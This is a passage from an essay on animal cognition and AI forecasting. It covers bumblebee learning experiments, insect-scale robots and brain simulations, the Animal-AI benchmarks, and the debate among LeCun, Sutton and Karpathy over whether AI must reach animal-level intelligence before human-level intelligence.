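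A harder task required two steps, with no reward for the first. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one to uncover sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, but no bee opened a box. Even the bees trained as demonstrators needed about two days of training, and they learned to push the blue tab only after the researchers temporarily put sugar water under it.

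Bridges and colleagues then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without receiving a reward for the first step. Only two of them opened ten or more boxes when they later foraged alone.

The successful bees may not have understood that the first step made the second possible. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs in separate movements, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. Five of the ten bees paired with a squeezer learned, and none of the five paired with the other kind of demonstrator did. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing brought the first step close enough to the reward for an ordinary association to form, and that observers following right behind a demonstrator ended up making the same movement. However, the sample is small, and if technique made no difference,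 all five learners would still have had squeezing demonstrators about 8 per cent of the time.

In the most striking result, from June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore and colleagues taught bumblebees that a blue artificial flower contained sugar water, then moved the flower to a ceiling too low for the bees to hover beneath it. To drink, a bee had to roll a ball under the flower and climb on top. According to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, 16 of 22 bees succeeded, and a few others tried hanging from the ceiling instead. Bees also succeeded when barriers hid the flower the whole time they rolled the ball, so they could not simply have steered towards it by sight. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* compares the study to Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana.

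Before the test, some bees had moved a ball to get at a reward, according to *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), although the university's account says nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball. The bees that had done this already had reason to associate a moving ball with food, but they still had to put the ball in a new place and use it as a step. That is harder to explain by association than the earlier results. Loukola, the senior author, says the team is not claiming that bees think like humans.

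### How flying helps a small network see

Movement may also explain how bees recognise patterns with poor eyesight and few neurons. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) model this in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*. A simulated eye sweeps across a picture and takes in five overlapping patches, one after another. The signals pass through 5,625 light receptors, then a layer of 625 neurons and one of 250. Each neuron in the next layer combines five inputs with different delays, so information from successive moments arrives together. The final stage imitates the mushroom bodies and learns from reward and punishment.

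Before any rewarded training, the researchers showed the network pictures of flowers and natural scenes. Its connections adjusted until different neurons responded to edges at different angles, as some neurons in real insects do. The network then learned to distinguish a plus sign from a multiplication sign, with 100 exposures to each. It did best when it scanned only the lower half of the pattern at normal speed, roughly as the researchers had seen bumblebees do.

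The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* draws large conclusions from this, suggesting that future robots could gather information by moving instead of relying on massive computing power. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, says the team determined the minimum number of neurons needed for difficult visual tasks, including recognising human faces.

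The journal's reviewers, whose comments appear with the preprint of *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, were more reserved about an earlier version. They noted that the researchers had varied the size of only one layer, so they could not know the minimum for the whole network. In most cases, the network recognised a pattern only if the sweep was the same as in training, and it could not tell the plus from the multiplication sign when it swept across the whole pattern. The researchers also chose the sweep, whereas a bee has to find a useful one for itself. The researchers replied that they had limited their claim about the minimum to the assumptions of their model, and they added an analysis of why the model failed on some patterns.

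### Insect-sized robots

A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram and carries its own fuel, sensors and brain. Robots approaching this size can fly, but they leave much of the equipment on the ground. In 2019, engineers at Harvard flew a 259-milligram version of their RoboBee without a wire. It flew for less than a second, drawing about 120 milliwatts from solar cells under lamps roughly three times as bright as sunlight. In early 2025, Kevin Chen's group at MIT reported a robot of about 750 milligrams that hovered for 1,000 seconds and could turn somersaults. It got its power through a wire and depended on outside cameras and a computer for control.

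Larger drones can carry everything they need, and engineers have learned from insects how to guide them using little memory. In 2024, Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology described a 56-gram drone, as heavy as about 500 honeybees, that retraces its route much as an ant might. On the way out, it estimates how far it has flown and stores an occasional panoramic snapshot. On the way back, it flies the estimated distance to the next snapshot, then corrects its position by moving until the view matches. It covered up to 100 metres with only 0.65 kilobytes of memory for the route. Without a map, however, a drone can follow a route it knows but cannot work out a new one.

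Another Delft drone, also from 2024, could hover, land and move sideways using a neural network that turned camera images into flight commands. The network ran on a chip that imitates the pulses of real neurons. Running it added only 7 to 12 milliwatts to the chip's power consumption, but the chip used nearly a watt even when idle.

These machines match insects at hovering or finding the way home, but none also looks for food, learns which flowers are worth visiting or recovers from damage as a bee does. In *Adaptive Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Mackenzie Mathis (2024) describes the wider problem of building machines that learn as they go, generalise and adapt quickly when their surroundings change as a major challenge.

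### Copying the worm and the fly

Instead of reproducing an animal's abilities one at a time, engineers could try to copy its nervous system and put the copy in a realistic body. This has proved hard even for the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons. Its wiring diagram leaves out some chemical signals and does not show how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Many combinations of these properties therefore fit the diagram, and most of them would not produce a working worm.

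Modellers have to fill in the missing values, and the results depend on how they do it. In 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere published BAAIWorm, a detailed simulation of 136 of the worm's neurons in a body with 96 muscles. They fitted the connection strengths to recordings of neural activity and trained the link between neurons and muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, an advance on crawling alone, but it does not learn.

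The complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, also from 2024, made similar work possible on a much larger scale. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate about 127,000 neurons. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. They inferred whether each connection excites or inhibits from the chemical that the neuron probably releases, and tuned only one number, the overall strength of the connections. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They also used the model to identify neurons involved in grooming the antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions that the team could compare with experiments on real flies were correct.

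This is strong evidence that wiring alone can explain some reflexes. But the simulated neurons are silent until someone activates them, the connections never change, and the model has no hunger or other internal state.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system using the measured connections between 64 types of neuron. They used machine learning to find the unknown properties of the cells, training the whole network to detect motion. The model's predictions of how neurons respond agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, but it made no predictions about the fly's behavior.

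Other teams have concentrated on the body. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) simulated a fly whose parts can move in 102 independent ways, along with the forces on its legs and wings. The simulated fly walks and flies realistically, but the artificial network that controls it was trained to imitate recordings of real flies and isn't based on the wiring of a fly's brain.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body developed in Switzerland, and released a video in which the fly walks to food, grooms itself and feeds. The developers chose a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and used their activity to switch on or steer ready-made movement programs, so the brain model does not control each leg. In a real fly, much of the leg control takes place in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the 2024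 diagram does not cover.

| Simulation | What it copies | What the developers fitted or added | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 worm neurons, body and muscles | Connection strengths, link to muscles | Zigzags towards food |
| Shiu and colleagues | About 127,000 fly neurons | Overall connection strength | Predicts activity for feeding and grooming |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system | Properties of cells and connections | Predicts responses to motion |
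| Vaxenburg and colleagues | Fly's body | Artificial network trained on real movements | Walks and flies |
| Eon Systems | Shiu's brain model and a fly's body | Links from chosen neurons to movement programs | Walks, grooms and feeds |

The simulations that show more of an animal's behaviour also required their developers to supply more of it. None learns from experience as a fly does, and none could survive in an unfamiliar place.

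### Which kind of insect-level AI exists

Machines have reached insect level in computing power and at selected tasks, such as sorting photographs and retracing a route. No robot or simulation described here matches the full range of a bee's behaviour, or even a fruit fly's. If the forecast requires a machine to match that full range, its first premise is still false, and the period it predicts between insect-level and human-level AI has not started.

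The bee experiments do not clearly raise the level machines must reach on any one test. Networks of five, nine and four units reproduced much of what bees did in tests of sameness, zero and counting, respectively, so these tests may be easier than their names suggest. Nobody has published an equally small model of the bees that rolled a ball under a flower. Unlike these networks, a bee can do all of this with one brain while it flies, finds its way home and decides what to do next.

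In comments to Scientific American, Loukola also concluded from his experiments that cognitive ability does not correlate with the number of neurons, and that larger brains may instead serve larger bodies or longer memories. If he is right, we could learn little from matching a bee about how much more computing power human-level AI needs. But success on a few tasks designed for bees is weak evidence for such a general claim, because those tasks leave out most of what larger brains can do.

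## Tests built for animals, and machines that are better at human tasks

Testing whether a machine can do everything a bee does gives a clear result but not a very informative one, because the machine fails whether it falls slightly short or far short. Psychologists who compare species get more graded results by giving crows, chimpanzees or octopuses the same kind of small problem, such as getting round a barrier to reach food, and seeing which problems each animal can solve. Animal-cognition benchmarks test AI on similar problems.

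So far, machines have mostly become good at what only people do before becoming good at what animals do. The ladder from insect to human assumes the opposite order, and these benchmarks are relevant to that assumption.

### The Animal-AI tests

In 2019, researchers at Cambridge, Imperial College London and elsewhere released the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated animal laboratory. According to the original paper, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), AI systems had become superhuman at particular problems but could not generalise to others. Animal psychologists had long designed tests for this weakness.

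The agent is a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It sees what is in front of it and can turn or move forwards and backwards. Green and yellow spheres ("fruit") stand for food, and red ones for something harmful. Researchers can use walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes to rebuild classic experiments.

Each attempt starts at zero points, and the score falls steadily by one point over the full time limit. Fruit adds points in proportion to its size. A green fruit also ends the attempt, while touching a red fruit or a red patch of floor ends it in failure. Every task has a pass mark. For example, if a green fruit is worth two points and the pass mark is 1.5, an agent that reaches the fruit after 30 per cent of the time scores 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and passes, but one that takes more than half the time fails.

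In the first Animal-AI Olympics, also in 2019, developers submitted 61 agents. Most had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring reward. The organisers gave the developers the arena and all the objects and told them that animals can solve the tasks, but kept the 300 tasks secret. Each task came in three versions with small differences, such as a new starting position.

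Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. They compared 52 children with 30 of the agents, leaving out any child or agent that could not manage the simplest level.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Agents compared with children |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach fruit in an open arena | Similar |
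| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several visible rewards | Similar |
| 3. Static obstacles | Go round walls or through tunnels to hidden fruit | Worse; no agent passed |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach fruit without touching dangerous floor | Worse |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out where fruit must be from where it is not | Worse |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks with walls and floor in new colours | Worse; no agent passed |
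| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | Worse |
| 8. Object permanence | Find fruit that has rolled out of sight | Worse; no agent passed |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger of several groups of fruit | Worse; no agent passed |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use a block or hook to get fruit | Worse; no agent passed |

"No agent passed" means none reached the average pass mark over the level's four tasks. Overall, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The two best agents earned 49 per cent, about three-quarters of a standard deviation below the average child. The children found the tool-use tasks hard too, but at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks.

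No animal took part in the benchmark, despite its name. The tasks copy experiments that various animals have passed in real laboratories, but an animal might do better or worse on a screen. Chimpanzees have learned to find hidden fruit in a different virtual world, so a direct comparison is possible in principle. Until someone makes one, we can't use a score below a ten-year-old's to judge whether the agent is below a rat.

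The children and the agents also had different advantages. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and years of experience with real objects. The agents had practised in the arena itself, and the winner, Trrrrr, had done so for 70 million steps. Its developer had rewarded it for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps.

Later agents did no better. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), an updated account of the platform, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3, an agent that had set a record in Minecraft. It learns a world model, which is an internal model that predicts what will happen next. They trained it on one of the three versions of each task, then tested it on all three. It would have come 25th of 64, behind agents that had never seen the tasks. PPO, a standard learning method, would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved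 at random. Trrrrr and the runner-up used customised versions of PPO, so its low placing probably reflects the training more than the method. Voudouris and colleagues thought more practice in a better order would help.

### What a pass proves

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist found that Hans was watching for small changes in his questioner's posture and stopping when he saw one. The main problem with using any animal test to rank machines is that a machine, like Hans, may get the right answers by using a different ability from the one being tested.

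A program in the same 2023 study would have come 27th of 64, just behind Dreamer-v3, without having the ability the test was meant to measure. It follows a few hand-written rules. It heads for fruit that it can detect, and if it gets stuck, it moves forwards and to a randomly chosen side. It learns nothing and has no concept of a hidden object.

Keeping the tasks secret stops an agent from memorising the answers, but a shortcut may still work on new tasks. Researchers therefore change something that shouldn't matter to an agent with the right ability. Voudouris and colleagues tested 30 agents on a simple navigation task with and without strangely coloured walls and floor. Almost all of them did worse with the strange colours, which suggests that they had learned to move towards fruit partly by relying on the look of the background. The children coped with such changes.

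A second comparison in the same study is less convincing. It used two mazes that differed only in where the agent and the fruit started. Agents did significantly worse on one of them than on an earlier maze (*p* = 0.03), but not on the other (*p* = 0.054). These results fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but they hardly differ.

Other controls remove the information that a simple strategy needs. If the lights go out while the agent is moving, it can't steer by reacting to each new image. If fruit rolls behind one of several walls, an agent that only approaches what it can see has nothing to approach. No single control excludes every shortcut, so researchers have built more than 12,000 variations on the hidden-object test alone.

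Controls can also demand too much. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to push food out of a tube without letting it drop into a hole. To check whether the animal understands the trap, researchers turn the tube over so that the hole is on top and harmless. An animal that still avoids the hole seems to be following a rule it doesn't understand. But human adults, who know that food doesn't fall upwards, sometimes avoid the harmless hole too. Children also do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook, as Betty the crow did, until they are 8 to 10 years old, yet nobody concludes that a crow is more intelligent than a seven-year-old. A single test can rank two minds in the wrong order even when both results are genuine.

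### Language models in the arena

If the problem with Trrrrr and Dreamer-v3 was their narrow training, a model trained on much of the internet might do better. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of the time, in the arena. Each model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short list of commands, such as "turn 90 degrees" and "go forward ten units". A program carried these out and sent back a new picture. The models could also write out their reasoning before they acted.

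The models attempted the same 40 tasks as the children, three times each. They managed some of the tasks in the first two levels, occasionally succeeded in levels 5, 6 and 8, and failed nearly everything else. The children did better at every level, and no model ever did better than the ten best agents from the competition. Adding an illustrated worked example to the instructions made little overall difference on the three easiest levels.

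The low scores do not necessarily mean that the models lacked common sense about objects, because the models also had trouble steering. A model saw nothing while its commands ran, so it could turn all the way round and miss a fruit it had swept past. It often lined itself up almost correctly, narrowly missed the fruit, and had to turn back. It could send only 30 lists of commands per attempt, whereas children and trained agents could adjust their course at every step. A person playing under the same limits would probably do badly too. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the reasoning that some tasks were meant to test.

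The models tested in the arena also date from 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, the best scores rose from under 1 per cent to at least 79 per cent between March and November 2026, so current models might no longer fail in the arena. A retest would need new tasks, because the organisers published the original ones after the competition and later models may have trained on them.

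Even a perfect score would cover only part of what an animal does, because the agent is a ball that glides over a flat floor and has no legs to control. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a successor in which the agent has limbs and must learn to move its body as well as decide where to go.

### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a version for animals, the embodied Turing test, in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). To pass, an artificial animal must deal with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. An artificial beaver might be tested on building a dam, and an artificial squirrel on jumping from tree to tree.

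Each species therefore has its own test. Zador and colleagues chose this standard to shift attention from games and language to abilities that all animals share, which evolution has refined for more than 500 million years. They expect building artificial animals with these abilities to provide a roadmap for the next generation of AI. Their reasoning resembles Brooks's and is open to the same objections.

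The test has one advantage over Animal-AI, which is that a squirrel's whole way of life is much harder to fake with a few rules than a choice between two arms of a maze. But its pass mark is less clear, since nobody has said how many dams, in what conditions, would be enough. A robot squirrel could also fail because its motors were weak or its battery heavy, and that would be little evidence about its intelligence. Simulating the body avoids this problem, provided the simulated branches bend and slip as real ones do.

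Separating intelligence from the body may be a mistake. In an essay in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton argues that a well-built body handles some of the control that the brain would otherwise have to do. She and her collaborators are building a model of the fruit fly that combines its nervous system with its mechanics. She also suggests that general intelligence may require a body, since people and some animals, the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent, all have one. This is weak evidence, because they are also all made of living cells.

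### Moravec's paradox in 2026

Moravec's paradox is his observation in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already equal adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that perception and movement have improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that they feel effortless because we do them unconsciously. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

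The contrast has since grown. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In early December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that one of the company's internal models had found the argument and that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version of it.

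General household robots remain far more limited. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed robot on wheels that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it did not always succeed on the first attempt. That October, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. 1X offered to have its staff remotely guide NEO through chores it had not learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot, a person was controlling everything it did, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in the robot's hands, motors and cameras.

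Moravec's explanation is one that fits, and another is that mathematics is unusually convenient for machine learning. A program can use a proof checker to test whether each attempt is correct, can make many attempts quickly, and can learn from centuries of written mathematics. A robot practising with dishes gets one attempt at a time, may break something, and has no comparable library of recorded movements to learn from. Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, gives a related reason in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience.

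Old skills that machines have practised a lot can help separate the explanations. Recognising objects by sight is far older than humans, yet programs became good at it in the 2010s, once researchers had collected millions of labelled photographs. Walking is also ancient, and four-legged robots now do it well on rough ground after millions of practice steps in simulation. Handling soft, slippery or fragile objects is much harder to simulate, and robots are still poor at it. The amount of practice available seems to predict which skills are hard for machines at least as well as the age of the skill does.

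This weakens the idea that AI will progress from insect level to human level by passing through the animals in order. If machines learn whatever has enough examples and quick feedback, there is no particular reason to expect them to gain skills in the order that evolution produced them. Progress in that order would make sense if old skills were hard for machines because they are old.

### LeCun's dog

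Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start AMI Labs, thinks AI has yet to reach the animal stage. In *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (December 2025), he argued that the hardest part is getting to the level of a dog, after which most of the ingredients for human-level AI are in place. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* notes that he is also well known for arguing that language models can't reach the intelligence of a cat.

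What he thinks they lack is a good world model. He often supports this by estimating how much a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Thirty trillion tokens of training text, at three bytes each, come to 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A small child has taken in about as much data as a large language model, and nearly all of the child's data shows how the physical world behaves. LeCun concludes that machines should learn from video by predicting an abstract version of what happens next, without unpredictable detail such as the movement of each leaf.

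The estimate shows that text is not the only large source of data, but it doesn't show that sight is essential, because children who are blind from birth receive almost none of those bytes and still develop human intelligence. There is some direct evidence for his method. V-JEPA 2, a system that his group at Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, picking up new objects and putting them in the right place in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of attempts. The system gained real skill from watching video, but a dog can do much more.

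The largest models already far surpass a cat in computing power and at any task that involves words. LeCun must mean the whole range of a cat's behaviour, and he is right by that standard.

Even if LeCun is also right about dogs, this doesn't support a short step from insect to human. A dog has roughly two billion neurons, about 2,500 times as many as a honeybee. On a logarithmic scale, a dog is two-thirds of the way from a bee to a person, so LeCun could accept that getting from insect to dog takes very long and still expect the rest to be quick.

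### Sutton's squirrel

Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language a small veneer. He thinks language models started in the wrong place, because they learned to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world, and their ordinary use gives them no signal about whether what they did was right. A squirrel tries things, sees the consequences and keeps learning all its life, without a teacher showing it the correct action.

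Patel objected that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. He added that text could give a model a reasonable starting point, from which it then learns by experience, and that a model can notice a mistake partway through a problem and change its approach. Sutton answered that people who build on human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and that methods that learn from experience alone eventually overtake theirs. This happened in Go, where AlphaGo began by studying human games and its successor AlphaZero became stronger without seeing any.

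Go may be a poor guide to the rest of the world, though. Karpathy (2025) points out in *Animals vs Ghosts* that Go is a simple, closed game, and that nobody has an algorithm that can be switched on in the real world and learn everything from experience. The training of leading models has also moved some way towards Sutton's position. Developers still begin by training on text, but they now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

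Sutton's claim is about *understanding* a squirrel, which is more than matching its behavior. If we understood how a squirrel learns, we would have a general method to try in a larger system. A convincing robot squirrel built from thousands of special-purpose parts might not give us such a method, so a machine could pass the squirrel's embodied Turing test without bringing us as close to human-level AI as Sutton expects.

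In a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), Patel suggested an evolutionary argument for Sutton's view. He said that evolution reached squirrel-like intelligence about 600 million years ago, almost as soon as there was enough oxygen, so the underlying algorithm might be simple. That date is much too early, since the first mammals appeared hundreds of millions of years after the first nervous systems.

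### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, thinks that today's developers are summoning "ghosts", imperfect imitations of the people who wrote the models' training documents, rather than building animals. In *The space of minds*, he attributes the difference to the pressures that shaped each kind of mind. Evolution favours broad competence because an animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die. Language models face no comparable penalty for failing at a task such as counting the letters in a word, so their abilities are much more uneven.

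Karpathy also disputes that a squirrel learns from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not have learned by moving its legs at random. Evolution must have built in most of that ability. Engineers can't repeat evolution, so they train models on text instead, which he calls "our crappy evolution".

Patel objected that the genome is too small for evolution to store knowledge the way a trained network does. A rough calculation supports him. Each letter of DNA carries two bits, and the last column below divides the genome's total bits by the number of synapses.

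| Animal | Letters in genome | Synapses | Bits of genome per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140 million | 130 million | 2 |
| Mouse | 2.7 billion | 200 billion to 1 trillion | 0.005 to 0.03 |
| Human | 3.1 billion | 100 trillion | 0.00006 |

Specifying which of a fly's 139,255 neurons a connection targets takes about 17 bits, so even a fly's genome can't list each connection. It could still describe much of the wiring with rules for whole cell types. A mammal's wiring has to depend far more on general rules for growth and learning. Karpathy largely accepted the point. He thinks training on text gives a model both knowledge and general problem-solving methods, and that future models might be better if developers could remove much of the knowledge and keep the methods.

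The zebra therefore weakens Sutton's example, but it doesn't show that text can replace evolution. Karpathy thinks further training might gradually make ghosts more like animals, or that the two might always differ, as aeroplanes and birds do. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that he is wrong.

### Whether language models skipped the animal stage

On the ladder view, machines must reach animal level before human level, and human level is close once they do. Language models are evidence against the first claim. Systems that can't do what a dog does have settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, which someone who took the order literally would not have expected.

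One reply is that language models build on animal abilities indirectly. People acquired those abilities first, then language, and the models learned from what people wrote down. On this view, the models' skill at human tasks doesn't show that such skill could have first developed without animal abilities.

As history, this is correct. It would matter for forecasting if inheritance also limited models to repeating what people had written. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that limit, since nobody had written those proofs before. The models still depended on human concepts and on questions that people had posed, and they worked in a field where a checker can confirm each success. Sutton could fairly say that these results don't affect his main point, because mathematics never required learning from the physical world. But a forecaster only needs to know whether inheriting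 human knowledge can take models to human level. If it can, AI doesn't have to match an animal first, and the time since anyone matched an insect is no evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

Inheritance should fail first where people have written little down. Nobody has described in words how hard to grip a wet glass, and a lot of skilled work depends on similar knowledge. Developers are now trying to record this knowledge by filming people at work and having them steer robots by hand. If robots improve quickly as these recordings accumulate, they lacked animal abilities mainly because of a shortage of data, as Karpathy's view would suggest. If robots still can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen after many more recordings, LeCun and Sutton will have a stronger case that something more basic is missing.

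The claim that human-level AI is a short step from animal-level AI is untested, because no machine has matched all the abilities of a dog or squirrel. Language models make the claim more plausible in one respect. Brooks and Schmidhuber had to assume that language and reasoning would come easily once machines had animal-level abilities, but anyone who builds a dog-level machine now can connect it to a system that already writes, programs and proves theorems. That might make the last step very short, regardless of how long it took evolution.

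Human-level AI might even arrive before animal-level AI, which would make the interval between them negative. Human-level AI is defined by cognitive tasks, so it does not obviously require a machine that can chase a ball through a wood, and AI might reach it while robots are still clumsier than dogs.

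## What separates humans from other animals

A chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons, which puts it about 90 per cent of the way from a honeybee to a human on a logarithmic scale. But chimpanzees have never farmed, written anything down or built an engine.

Researchers have three main explanations for what separates humans from other animals. The first is scale, meaning that humans have a larger version of an ape's brain and spend longer learning with it. The second is that human brains have a reasoning mechanism that ape brains lack. The third is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns from the last and adds to its knowledge. These explanations can be combined, but separately they lead to different predictions.

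| Explanation | A person who somehow grew up alone would be | To match people, AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Much cleverer than an ape | More computing power and training |
| New mechanism | Able to reason in ways no ape can | An idea that nobody may have had yet |
| Cumulative culture | Not very different from an ape | Access to what people have learned |

Nobody could ethically raise a child alone to find out, so the evidence is indirect.

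### A larger primate brain

The human brain is about seven times as large as one would expect for a mammal of our weight, and biologists long took this as a sign that it was special. Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that the comparison is misleading, because different groups of mammals build their brains differently. Her laboratory counted the cells in the brains of more than 30 species and found that mass follows a simple rule:

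brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)ᵇ

In rodents, *b* is about 1.5, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is roughly 35 times as heavy. In primates, *b* is about 1.0, and the same increase makes the brain only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have about 12 billion neurons. Ours has 86 billion, as expected for a primate brain of that size.

The human brain's proportions are ordinary too. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it fits every primate scaling rule the team had tested, including the ratio of neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to those elsewhere. Humans stand out for the total number of neurons in the cortex. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, people have 16 billion, gorillas and orangutans 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion. An elephant has more neurons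 than a person overall, but only about a third as many in its cortex.

Anatomists disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and abstract thought, is proportionally larger in people than in other primates. Herculano-Houzel's team found that it takes up the same share of the brain in both. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites much older measurements in which it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human cortex and 17 per cent of a chimpanzee's. Part of the disagreement is about where the region's boundaries lie. Whales are a more serious problem for the idea that neuron numbers explain everything. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, far more than a person.

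More neurons may make an animal cleverer, but they also need more energy, which partly explains why other species did not evolve more of them. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, whatever the species, so a human brain uses 516, about a quarter of the body's total. Going from an orangutan-sized brain to ours would take another 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape living on raw plants would struggle to find. She thinks cooking solved this problem for our ancestors, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat.

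Carl Shulman, whose work with Bostrom on evolution appeared earlier, argues in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, his interview with Patel, that bigger brains are useful only if the animal lives long enough to learn how to use them. Suppose a small mammal has a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months. Half of these animals survive a three-month childhood, but only one in 1,024 survives a childhood of 30 months. A long childhood spent learning is therefore a bad strategy for a mouse, even if it would make the survivors much cleverer.

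Our ancestors were large and long-lived, had hands, and lived among others who could teach them. Each of these made a bigger brain more worthwhile. Whales, for example, have large brains but no hands, so they can do less with what they know. Language and tools then increased the benefit of a bigger brain, since there was more to learn, and better tools helped our ancestors get the food it needed. Shulman thinks this feedback explains why our brains tripled in size while those of other animals did not.

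The argument works better for mice than for elephants and orcas. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman guessed that being clever is four to ten times less useful to such animals than to people, because they have fewer ways to use it. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and an orca at least 60 times as much. An animal's energy use rises with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of its weight, so these animals use 12 to 22 times as much energy as we do, and a human-sized brain would take a correspondingly smaller share of it. On these figures, that share shrinks by more than the benefit does, so extra cortex should have been a better use of energy for elephants than for humans. Shulman conceded that his explanations were "not fully satisfying".

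Differences among living people also give only modest support. Shulman told Patel that the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is 0.25 to 0.3, and estimated that doubling brain size would raise ability by about two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. By the same reckoning, tripling it would add a little under 50. That is a large gain, but it seems too small to explain the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer. However, differences within one species may be a poor guide to differences between species, and this comparison leaves out our longer childhood.

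The fossil record suggests that a large brain was not enough to produce modern technology. From the volume of fossil skulls, Herculano-Houzel estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for the Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. Those last figures are within the modern range. *Homo sapiens* has had brains about as large as ours for most of its 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so an increase in the number of neurons doesn't explain the change from hunting with spears to building computers.

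### A way of reasoning that animals lack

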